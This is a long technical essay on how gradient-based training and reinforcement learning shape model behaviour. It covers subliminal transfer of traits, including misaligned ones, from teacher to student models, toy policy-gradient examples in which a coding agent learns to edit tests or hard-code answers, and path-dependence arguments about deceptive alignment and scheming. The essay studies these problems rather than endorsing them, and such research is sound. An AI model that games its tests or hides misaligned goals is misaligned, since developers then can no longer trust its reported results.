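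The example could describe a model that predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, each measured in suitable units relative to its average. The 0.9 in A means that the two features overlap heavily, since larger houses have more rooms. Both features go with higher prices, so both weights rise at first. As the weight on floor area grows, floor area accounts for most of what the number of rooms seemed to explain. But for a given floor area, a house with more rooms has smaller ones and sells for less, so the weight on rooms then has to fall. Gradient descent makes this correction slowly because few houses have many rooms for their size. An optimizer that rescaled the gradient by A⁻¹ would lower the weight on rooms, the second coordinate, from the first step.

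The same could happen with two tendencies in a language model that lead to the same actions on most training tasks. Early updates would strengthen both, and only tasks where they lead to different actions would eventually separate them. Whether that happens during a run depends on how common those tasks are and how long the run lasts.

Neural networks show reversals of this kind. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of plants and animals. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining the network without "dog" gave the same pattern.

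In Pythia, a family of language models, Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal between opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets. Learning one helped with the other very early in training, then began to interfere with it as the model learned to distinguish them. Their main measure is how the losses on two examples vary together across nearby settings of the weights, which is not exactly the dot product in the formula. They also warn that summing an example's effects over a training run can hide its role, because the early and late effects may cancel.

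### A direction claim with a proof

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) proved a direction claim about *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs, in *Subliminal Learning*. In one experiment, a teacher that favored owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls, trained a student on the remaining numbers, and found that the student came to favor owls too. The same method transmitted misaligned behavior.

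*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) summarizes the theorem, which applies to a student and a teacher that started from the same weights. In expectation, a single, sufficiently small gradient step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever inputs the developer uses.

A version for squared error is short, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure. Let δ be the teacher's weights minus the shared starting weights θ_0, and let D be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each weight. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Dδ, and the student's first imitation step is αDᵀDδ. The dot product of this step with δ is α‖Dδ‖², which cannot be negative.

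Now suppose the teacher had taken one small gradient step of size ε on a loss of its own, L_T, so that δ = −ε∇L_T(θ_0). The student's step then changes that loss by approximately

⟨∇L_T(θ_0), αDᵀDδ⟩ = −(α/ε) ‖Dδ‖² ≤ 0

To first order, imitating the teacher on any input either lowers the teacher's own loss or leaves it unchanged. The result does not give the size of the change. It also applies only to a step from θ_0, because the student's gradient and matrix D change once the student has moved.

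Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a full training run. They used an experiment from the original paper with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten digit outputs and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 runs, the students averaged 55 percent accuracy on digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

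On 78 percent of steps, the student's update pointed in a direction that improved digit classification. The average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The weak alignment was therefore responsible for the learning. The theorem did not guarantee that the alignment would persist, so the researchers had to measure it. A penalty that reduced the alignment early in training and faded over the run still left accuracy at 49 percent.

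The requirement that steps be small also matters. Chauhan and Shah varied the teacher's learning rate in a similar experiment. Students reached 54 percent accuracy when the rate was 0.0003 but were at chance when it was 0.01, even though the teachers trained at the higher rate still classified 95 percent of digits correctly. Those teachers had moved too far from the shared starting weights.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied the dot-product formula to individual training examples for language models, with φ measuring how far a student had moved toward the teacher's trait. The predicted effect of one step closely matched the actual effect. The researchers also scored each example by how much more likely the teacher's trait made it. At the start of training, this score correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the example's effect in one step.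 When they sorted examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and the student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of the difference comes from averaging over groups, which removes the noise of single examples, but the result is also consistent with a small bias that accumulates over many steps.

Researchers disagree about how much the optimizer matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters picked up the teacher's trait under Adam when training changed only a small set of added weights. They did not pick it up when training changed all the weights, or under plain gradient descent, even though the loss fell about as low with plain gradient descent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026)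 trained all the weights of a much smaller model with plain gradient descent, and the trait transferred, but they used a far higher learning rate than Adam needs. Results also depend on the context in which researchers measure φ. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student's new preference weakens or disappears if the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, differs from the one used in training.

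Without a shared starting point, the proof fails because the difference between teacher and student is no longer a small step δ, and the same direction may mean different things in the two models' weights. Tang and colleagues found that transfer can still occur, though usually much more weakly. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. In Tang and colleagues' number-sequence experiments on Pythia models, 97 percent of students that shared the teacher's starting model came to favor the target animal more than any control student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. But when the teacher instead supplied its probabilities for every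 token of text the student had written, students that shared its starting model had no consistent advantage.

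## A three-action example in which the two claims disagree

In reinforcement learning, an update can raise the expected reward and still make the best response rarer. Three possible responses are enough to show this. Suppose a coding task has ten tests, and the reward is the share of them that pass. Response A passes all ten, response B passes nine and response C passes none. The agent currently gives A with probability 0.05, B with probability 0.60 and C with probability 0.35, so its expected reward is

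J = 0.05 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.59

To keep the arithmetic exact, assume that the training program knows the true gradient and that each response has its own adjustable score, called a *logit*. A function called *softmax* turns the logits z into probabilities:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A language model uses the same function to get the probability of each next token, but all its logits depend on the same weights.

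### Reward rises while the best response becomes rarer

For a softmax policy of this kind, the gradient of expected reward has a simple form:

∂J/∂z_i = π_i (r_i − J)

The difference r_i − J is the *advantage* of response i, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. The factor π_i appears because changing the logit of a rare response hardly affects what the agent does. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, and we measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, each probability changes at the rate

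dπ_i/dt = π_i (dz_i/dt − Σ_j π_j dz_j/dt)

The formulas give these rates of change at the starting probabilities.

| Response | Reward | Probability | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | +0.0205 | −0.001 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.60 | +0.186 | +0.087 |
| C | 0 | 0.35 | −0.2065 | −0.086 |

Expected reward rises at about 0.078 per unit of time, almost entirely because B replaces C. A's logit rises, but A loses probability because the probability-weighted average logit rises about twice as fast, at 0.040 per unit of time. A has the largest advantage (0.41, compared with 0.31 for B), but B's logit rises much faster because B is twelve times as likely.

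The endpoint claim about A is true because the policy with the highest expected reward takes A every time. The direction claim about A is false because the next update makes A less likely. For B, the endpoint claim is false and the direction claim is true.

If A edits the tests and B is an honest fix that misses one case, the optimal agent edits the tests, but training is currently making such edits rarer. If instead A is a complete fix and B is a hard-coded answer that passes nine tests, the optimal agent is honest, but training is moving the agent toward the hard-coded answer.

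### The optimum arrives eventually

A's probability falls only temporarily. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients and a small enough learning rate converges to the highest possible expected reward. With several states, the proof also requires training to start from each of them with positive probability. In this example, A's probability therefore approaches 1 but never reaches it, because a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite logit.

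B's logit rises only while B's reward is above the expected reward, so it starts to fall once the expected reward passes 0.9. An illustrative state, not computed by following the run, has probabilities 0.040, 0.957 and 0.003. The expected reward there is 0.901, and A's probability is now rising at about 0.0002 per unit of time while B's falls at nearly the same rate. Both direction claims have reversed sign, but the endpoint claims have not changed.

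*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a sufficient condition for this turn to have happened in a problem with three actions. With these rewards, the condition is that A is at least 4.5 times as likely as C. A starts out a seventh as likely as C, but the ratio of A's probability to C's always rises because A's reward is above average and C's is below.

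The same paper proves that the shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates. The constant is larger when the best action's minimum probability during training is smaller, and it can be enormous. In one example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a run starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 was close to optimal after 100 updates. A run starting from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 first moved toward the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

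Once C's probability is close to zero, the log-odds of A against B rise at a rate of 0.2 π_A π_B. If A's probability at that point is a small number p, A takes roughly 5/p units of time to become as likely as B, or about 50,000 units when p is one in ten thousand. Stopping the run before then leaves an agent that nearly always chooses B.

Long delays can also lose a lot of reward when a task involves many successive decisions. In such tasks, softmax policy gradient can take exponential time or longer to bring the shortfall below a fixed level, according to the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023).

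### Another optimizer raises the best response at once

The ordinary gradient gives the steepest improvement for a given distance in the weights. The *natural gradient* instead measures distance by how much the agent's response probabilities change. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix called the Fisher information, which takes the place of P in the general update rule.

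For a softmax with one logit per response, Agarwal and colleagues show that this multiplication removes the factor π_i, so each logit changes in proportion to its response's advantage, however rare the response is. From the same starting probabilities, the logits of A, B and C change at rates of +0.41, +0.31 and −0.59. A's probability now rises at 0.05 × 0.41 = 0.0205 per unit of time.

B still gains more in absolute terms (0.186), but A gains relative to B. The odds of A against B grow by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 10.5 percent, per unit of time. With exact gradients, A's probability never falls, because no other response has a higher reward and so A's reward is always above average. If A started at a probability of one in ten thousand and B were the only alternative, A would catch up with B in about 92 units of time instead of 50,000.

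The reward, starting probabilities and optimum are the same under the ordinary gradient and the natural gradient, but the next update makes A more likely under only one of them. Researchers often interpret PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, as an approximation to the natural gradient, so the ordinary gradient is not a reliable guide to whether a practical method will make A more likely.

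### Coverage collapse

*Coverage* is how readily a model produces the best responses when sampled. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, contrary to a common assumption, it can be very hard to strengthen a skill with reinforcement learning even if the starting model already shows it fairly often. This holds even with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response.

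Their construction resembles the three-response example. One response earns 1, another earns 1 − 3ε for some small ε, and a large number of others earn nothing. The starting model gives the best response with probability 1/6 and the second-best with probability 1/3, and it splits the remaining half equally among the rest. Sampling the best response from the starting model would therefore take six attempts on average. The formal coverage number is the average of one divided by the probability of a best response, which is 6 here. Larger numbers mean worse coverage.

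At first, the second-best response takes probability from all the others. Its logit rises quickly because it is both common and well rewarded. The best response loses probability at almost the same rate as the worthless ones. Expected reward rises at every update during this phase, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress.

By the theorem, the coverage number must exceed exp(1/(4√ε))/7 at some point before the run can settle within ε of the maximum reward. With a learning rate of α, settling there takes at least exp(1/(4√ε))/(630 α√ε) updates. If ε is 0.0001, the probability of the best response drops from one in six to less than one in ten billion. With a learning rate of 0.2, the largest that the theorem covers, the run needs at least 57 billion updates.

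In that example the second-best response earns 0.9997, so an agent stuck on it loses almost no reward. The delay is harmless for a developer who cares only about reward, but it matters for claims about behavior, because two responses that earn nearly the same reward could differ in every other way.

A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. Because the penalty also shifts the optimum, a run can settle within ε of the maximum reward only if the penalty's strength β is at most about 2.2ε. A penalty this weak has little effect until the best response has become exponentially rare.

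Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong but repeatedly replace the reference with the latest version of the model, so that modest changes accumulate as in the earlier five-round example. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the policy after t rounds is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original starting model. The best response gains on every other response in every round, just as it does under exact natural-gradient updates. Huang and colleagues also proved that approximate solutions are good enough if their errors are small. For most prompts, every later version of the model then gives a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. For softmax policies whose logits are linear in fixed features, the number of updates grows as a power of 1/ε, not exponentially.

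They illustrated the difference with an example where the rewards were 1, 0.8 and 0 and the starting model gave the best response one time in sixteen. With a weak penalty toward the original model, training first reached an expected reward of 0.99 after 7,364 updates. With a stronger penalty and a new reference every 100 updates, it took 2,911 updates, and with a new reference every 10, it took 520. Several language-model recipes, including DeepSeek R1's, already reset the reference from time to time.

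### Mediocre responses and mistaken rewards

If a second-best response can delay training, giving it too little reward might help. In the three-response example, suppose the developer scores B at 0 instead of 0.9. The expected reward falls to 0.05, and A is now the only response with an above-average reward. A's probability rises at about 0.0035 per unit of time instead of falling at 0.001.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They considered one best response, one mediocre response whose reward is above the starting average, and any number of bad responses. If the best response starts out rare enough compared with the mediocre one, training on the true reward takes longer than training on a reward that gives the mediocre response the minimum score. Making the best response rarer at the start can make this difference arbitrarily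 large. On the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and then hardly changes, because the gradient almost vanishes when one response has nearly all the probability.

A reward error can therefore speed up training even though the optimal policy under the wrong reward is no better than before. Other errors have little or no effect. If a bad response's score is wrong but still below the starting average, training usually makes that response less likely anyway. Scoring C at 0.2 in the three-response example would be such an error.

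Errors on very rare responses also have little effect in a run of limited length. Suppose the reward is wrong only for one exploit. Shang and colleagues proved that, if the agent's initial probability of trying the exploit is low enough, training on the wrong reward and training on the true one produce nearly identical policies up to any chosen time. The threshold for "low enough" shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. If the exploit is the best response under the wrong reward, the error completely changes the optimum but barely changes the result of the run. This holds even with exact gradients, which account for every response, including those that a real run would never sample.

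A bad response with only a middling reward can do harm if it starts out more common than the best response. The optimum is still good, but the agent may give the bad response for most of the training run.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Each prompt included two additional instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half credit for each instruction followed, and the other gave credit only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, half credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model followed both about equally often at the start, either reward usually worked. But in some cases with very unequal starting rates, half credit taught both instructions quickly and the all-or-nothing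 reward failed. The starting rates therefore help predict what the model will learn, but they don't determine it.

The categories were modestly predictive in a second test, which compared 13 reward models by how much they improved each of four language models. A measure of reward-model accuracy that ignores some of the harmless errors usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement was still below 0.4.

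### When sampling makes the loss permanent

With exact gradients, the probability of the best response always recovers eventually. Real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses, and with some methods that probability can then fall toward zero and never recover. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed this for the natural gradient in a problem with two responses, which earn rewards of 1 and 0.

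The method estimates the natural gradient from a single attempt. It subtracts a baseline b from the reward, divides by the sampled response's probability, and changes that response's logit in proportion to the result. If b is negative, even a reward of 0 is above the baseline, so every response becomes more likely whenever the agent tries it. Each time the agent tries the worse response, the better one becomes less likely, and its probability can shrink so fast that the agent never returns to it.

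Chung and colleagues give a lower bound on the chance of this. If the better response starts with a probability of 10 percent, the learning rate is 0.1 and the baseline is −1, the agent has at least a 31 percent chance of never trying it. In their experiments with three learning rates, the share of runs that ended up on the worse response rose with the rate, from 5 to 14 to 22 percent.

In this example, the average update raises the log-odds of the better response by the same amount at every step, and the optimal policy always gives that response. Both the direction claim and the endpoint claim are true, yet a substantial share of runs end with an agent that almost never gives the better response. The average update does not describe these runs, because each early attempt changes which responses the agent will try later.

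Reducing the noise doesn't always help. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues found that the baseline that minimizes the noise can lead the agent to settle on the second-best response, because that baseline can fall below 0.7. A noisier baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees that the agent finds the best response.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any number of responses. With positive rewards and no baseline, the sampled natural gradient has some chance of settling permanently on any one of them, including the worst. They also proved a general trade-off between speed and reliability. If a method learns only from its own attempts, with no outside information about which response is best, and its shortfall can shrink faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates, then it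 must have some chance of failing to reach the optimum. The natural gradient is much faster than the ordinary one when gradients are exact, but the ordinary one is safer when they are sampled, because its chance of remaining short of the optimum by any given amount goes to zero.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient also reaches the optimum if the baseline is the policy's current expected reward, which makes the updates less aggressive. The group-average baseline common in language-model training estimates that quantity, so the kind of permanent commitment that Chung and colleagues described may be less common there. However, the theorem does not cover estimated baselines in large networks. Another solution is to keep sampling every response with a reasonable probability, but this is impractical for a language model.

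Even a method that is certain to recover in the long run can fail in a run of realistic length. In the illustrative state where B has a probability of 0.957, about 70 percent of groups of eight attempts would consist entirely of B and so produce no update. Only 28 percent would include A. Once the probability of the best response has collapsed to one in ten billion, a real run would almost certainly never sample it again.

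### Shared weights can reverse the sign

Most of these results are for a single prompt, with each response treated as one choice with its own logit. In a language model, all responses share the same weights, which can strengthen or undo the effects described above.

The simplest model of sharing gives each response a fixed list of features and makes its logit a weighted sum of them. The logit of response i then changes at the rate

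dz_i/dt = Σ_j s_ij π_j (r_j − J)

where s_ij is the dot product of the two responses' features and measures their similarity. Suppose that each response has a similarity of 1 with itself, and that C has nothing in common with the other two. If A and B have a similarity of 0.5, the large push on B also lifts A, and A's probability rises at about 0.003 per unit of time. If their similarity is −0.5, A's probability falls at about 0.005, five times as fast as without sharing. A similarity of about 0.12 is enough to stop A's decline.

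Sharing can also remove the guarantee that training reaches the optimum. Shang and colleagues showed that if the features of the best and the mediocre response point in opposing directions, the policy may never reach the best response, even with exact gradients. In a neural network, the similarities also change as the weights change, so a direction claim about a real model requires measurements on that model.

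## When the starting point and route decide the result

An endpoint claim can describe the outcome of training without an analysis of the route if every run under consideration gets close enough to an optimum with the claimed property. Three mathematical conditions relate a run's updates to where it ends up, and each guarantees something different.

### Conditions that link updates to a destination

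The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality* requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum L*:

½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μ (L(θ) − L*), for some μ > 0

Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖². The excess L − L* therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2μt), where t is again the learning rate times the number of updates. The run can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, because the gradient is zero only where the loss is minimal. If the value gap Δ is also positive, any run longer than log[(L(θ_0) − L*)/Δ]/(2μ) produces a model with the property, wherever it started.

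Without a value gap, the inequality leaves open which minimum the run reaches. *On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning* (2018) points out that it is compatible with whole continuous families of minima. A small example is

L(θ) = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²

which satisfies the inequality with μ = 2. Every point on the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 is a minimum. The gradient always changes both coordinates by the same amount, so a run from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5) and a run from (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both reach zero loss, but the second coordinate is positive in one and negative in the other. Researchers call a training method's tendency to reach some minima and not others its *implicit bias*. In linear problems like this one, as has long been known, gradient descent reaches the minimum nearest to its starting point.

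Whether neural networks satisfy the inequality depends on their size. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) argues that very wide networks satisfy a version of it across most of weight space. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that the inequality can fail even close to a global minimum in small networks with only slightly more neurons than the task needs.

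In reinforcement learning, μ can be so small that the guarantee is of little practical use. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) uses an inequality of this type to prove exponential convergence when the objective includes a bonus for randomness. But according to *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026), the constant for softmax policies with this bonus is exponentially small in the parameters of the problem. If μ were one in a billion, the shortfall would be guaranteed to halve only within about 350 million units of time.

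*One-point convexity* is a stronger condition, which concerns one particular optimum θ*:

⟨∇L(θ), θ − θ*⟩ ≥ m ‖θ − θ*‖², for some m > 0

It means that each small step has a component toward θ*, so the distance to θ* shrinks at least as fast as exp(−mt). The earlier house-price example satisfies it with m = 0.1. The weights got closer to the optimum at every update, even while the second coordinate rose from 0 to 0.32 before falling toward −0.53. Convergence to a known point therefore doesn't determine which way a single property moves at each step, but the bound on the distance does limit how long the property can keep the wrong sign. After 99 updates the remaining distance is less than 0.53, so the second coordinate must be negative, and it had already turned negative at the 64th.

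One-point convexity cannot hold in a region with a second minimum, because the gradient is zero at that minimum, which makes the left side of the inequality zero too. It therefore fails around any minimum that belongs to a continuous family, as minima in large networks normally do.

The remaining condition concerns the property itself, not an optimum. If every update raises φ by at least δ until φ reaches the threshold c, reaching c takes at most (c − φ(θ_0))/δ updates. In the earlier example, where the test-editing rate starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.0001 percentage points per update, reaching 10 percent would take 99,000 updates. For the final model to have the property, φ must also stay above the threshold until training stops.

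### High and low path dependence

Researchers have rarely proved any of these conditions for real networks, so people argue more loosely about how much the route matters. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described two possibilities. Under *high path dependence*, different runs can produce very different models, and predicting the result requires considering how many steps lead to each kind of model and how much each step improves performance. Under *low path dependence*, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on.

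The evidence at the time was mixed. Copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently, and reinforcement learning runs with identical settings could succeed or fail. Evidence for low path dependence came from *grokking*, in which a network trains for a long time on an arithmetic task without learning the general rule, then learns the exact algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence and thought that intermediate cases were possible.

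*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* distinguishes how well a model partway through training predicts the final model from how well one training run predicts another. The term "path dependence" covers both, and the post leaves open whether they are correlated. In the comments, one reader argued that path dependence probably varies between training processes, so developers could choose a process partly on that basis.

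Even within a single run, how well one checkpoint predicts later ones depends on the stage of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tracked which test items drew the most sycophantic responses from a model at successive checkpoints. In most model families, neighboring pretraining checkpoints shared little of this pattern beyond what the models' answers without pressure explained (an added correlation of 0.01 to 0.13). Within post-training, the added correlation was 0.65 to 0.99 for two families. In another model, K2-Horizon, the pattern persisted between checkpoints in the middle of training but predicted little about the final model.

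In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith states a condition under which the path does not affect the result. If training favors one kind of model over the others, and can always "find a way" to it, then enough training produces that kind of model from any starting point. The favored model need not be the only one with the best score, since training may favor one of several tied models because it is simpler. Carlsmith does not assume that the condition holds, and notes that people discussing scheming often assume that the order of learning has a lasting influence.

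The case for the condition rests on the number of weights. At a local minimum, no small change to the weights lowers the loss, but a network with billions of weights has a great many directions in which the loss could fall. Networks also seem to have many low-loss paths between solutions that look quite different.

But training won't necessarily follow a path between two solutions. In the example with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, a line of zero loss connects all the solutions, and gradient descent never moves along it because the gradient there is zero. Adding a small penalty, 0.0005(θ₁² + θ₂²), makes the loss vary along the line and leaves a single optimum with both coordinates near 0.5. Given enough time, training reaches this optimum by any route, but the result of a run of ordinary length still depends on the route. A run from (1, −1) gets very close to its minimum loss within a few units of time, although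 its second coordinate stays negative for about 690 units.

What a model learns early can also keep it from learning alternatives. Once one feature handles part of a task, the remaining error is small, and so is the gradient that would build another feature for that part. In reinforcement learning, training can reinforce a better response only after the model samples it, and coverage collapse can make that response too rare to sample.

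### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay near its start

A pass/fail reward usually leaves many policies tied for the best score, so the starting model can influence which one training reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. They used a pass/fail reward with no KL penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. Across dozens of settings, they compared the results with those of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers.

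At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier abilities. To study the cause, the researchers trained a small network to name any digit with the same parity as the digit in a picture, so that many answers were equally correct. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71 percent in the language models. When the researchers drew the supervised labels from the correct distribution closest to the starting network, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on how close the solution is to the starting point, whichever method finds it.

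The training data seem to explain the closeness. A method that learned only from the model's own successful attempts behaved much like full reinforcement learning, while a method that used both good and bad examples from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the lower forgetting to on-policy data rather than to a KL penalty or how advantages are computed. Generating new examples at every pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, but examples generated once by the initial model were not enough.

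Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theorem. Under certain conditions, policy gradient with a pass/fail reward converges to

π† = the policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_0) among all optimal policies the model can represent

where π_0 is the starting model. If the model can represent any policy, π† is the starting model conditioned on passing, the same policy that Dymetman obtained with a vanishing penalty. The coding agent in the earlier example, which starts with 50 percent fixes and 1 percent test edits, would again end up editing in about 2 percent of attempts.

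The proof assumes that each round fits the model almost completely to its own passing responses. Ordinary small gradient steps need not do this. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, the balance between fixing and editing changes at the rate

d/dt log(π_fix / π_edit) = (π_fix − π_edit)(1 − J)

so the more common passing response gains on the other for as long as some attempts fail. By the time this agent passes 99 percent of the time, it edits the tests in only about 0.2 percent of attempts. If the starting rates were the other way round, the same training would leave honest fixes at 0.2 percent. The natural gradient would preserve the original ratio, as in the theorem. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks need not meet the theorem's conditions, and they offer it as an explanation of a tendency.

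### Differences between random seeds

A *random seed* fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights. Training the same model with several seeds shows how much an outcome depends on those choices. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with five seeds. They used KL divergence to measure how much predictions on the same text differed between seeds. The predictions grew more alike until about update 256, while the models were learning how common each word is. They then diverged until about update 2,000, as the models began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly grew more alike again, while the smallest models' predictions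 ended about as different as they had started.

*How a model got its weights* reports a similar pattern for particular behaviors, such as the choice between "gave him the ball" and "gave the ball to him". In both analyses, larger models agree more across seeds, as one would expect if path dependence in pretraining falls with size. But Fehlauer and colleagues also found that on rare words, the models were less alike after training than before.

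The seed can determine whether a model learns a specific skill at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. Some small models learned to do this and others of the same size never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, models from all ten seeds learned it, but at different times. The researchers could produce the skill early by copying a few attention patterns, which control what parts of the text a model uses, from one checkpoint into the checkpoint before it. Models that learned the skill did not lose it later.

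When runs with different seeds fall into separate groups like this, the average result describes none of them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) made the same point with two small Qwen models. The researchers reset the models' upper layers at random 80 times for each mixture of training data. Near the scale at which a skill appears, the useful forecast is the probability that a run lands in each group.

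Two sets of reinforcement learning runs suggest that scores can be more consistent across seeds than other properties. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to write code, with three seeds for each of three ways of filtering the tests. The pass rate was 61.7 percent (standard deviation 0.5 points) with one filter and 61.6 percent (standard deviation 0.2) without filtering, yet the mix of failure types differed between filters in the same way on every seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behavior depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs that rewarded accuracy, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 in three that rewarded faithful reasoning. Runs with the same reward differed by more than the two rewards did, so comparing one run of each could have favored either reward. Both studies are small, but the contrast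 makes sense because training pushes every run toward a higher score and puts little pressure on properties that barely affect it.

### Training order and the pretrained start

The effect of order begins with two updates. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on data A and then one on data B. Write g for each gradient at the starting weights and H for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The first step changes the weights by −αg_A, so the second uses the gradient g_B − αH_B g_A instead of g_B. Doing the same for the opposite order and subtracting gives

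θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ α² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The difference is of order α², so it is small compared with the steps themselves. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used this formula to tell two models apart by the order in which they had seen the data, and was right in 92 percent of cases across four language models. The trace of that order faded with further training. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the difference is of order α, because the optimizer's running averages also depend on the data order.

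Small differences like these need not produce a different kind of model. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared four orderings of the same pretraining data in a 14-million-parameter model. With every ordering, the model went through the same broad phases, and only the time spent in each phase differed. The analysis allowed just five phases, so it could have missed finer differences.

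Order can matter much more between stages of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches of a 1-billion-parameter model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens of one kind of text, then gave all six identical instruction tuning. After that, a branch trained on ordinary web text and one trained on safety-related text scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach both branches to find greatest common divisors. The two branches reached nearly the same accuracy, 59.4 and 58.7 percent, but refusal of harmful requests fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

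This is a problem for direction claims based on behavior alone. The two branches began the same reinforcement learning with nearly equal φ, but φ fell almost three times as far in one as in the other. The rate of change depends on ∇φ and ∇L at the current weights, and these gradients can differ between two models that behave alike. The web branch also shows the limits of RL's Razor, since a model can lose an earlier behavior even under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

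Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving two branches the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, then training both with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by about 21 points when the safety text came last and by 36 when it came first. The safety branch's advantage under DPO shrank with more earlier pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. Developers who train for trillions of tokens may therefore see little effect from such a short final stage, although a longer one could still matter. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgment about harm.

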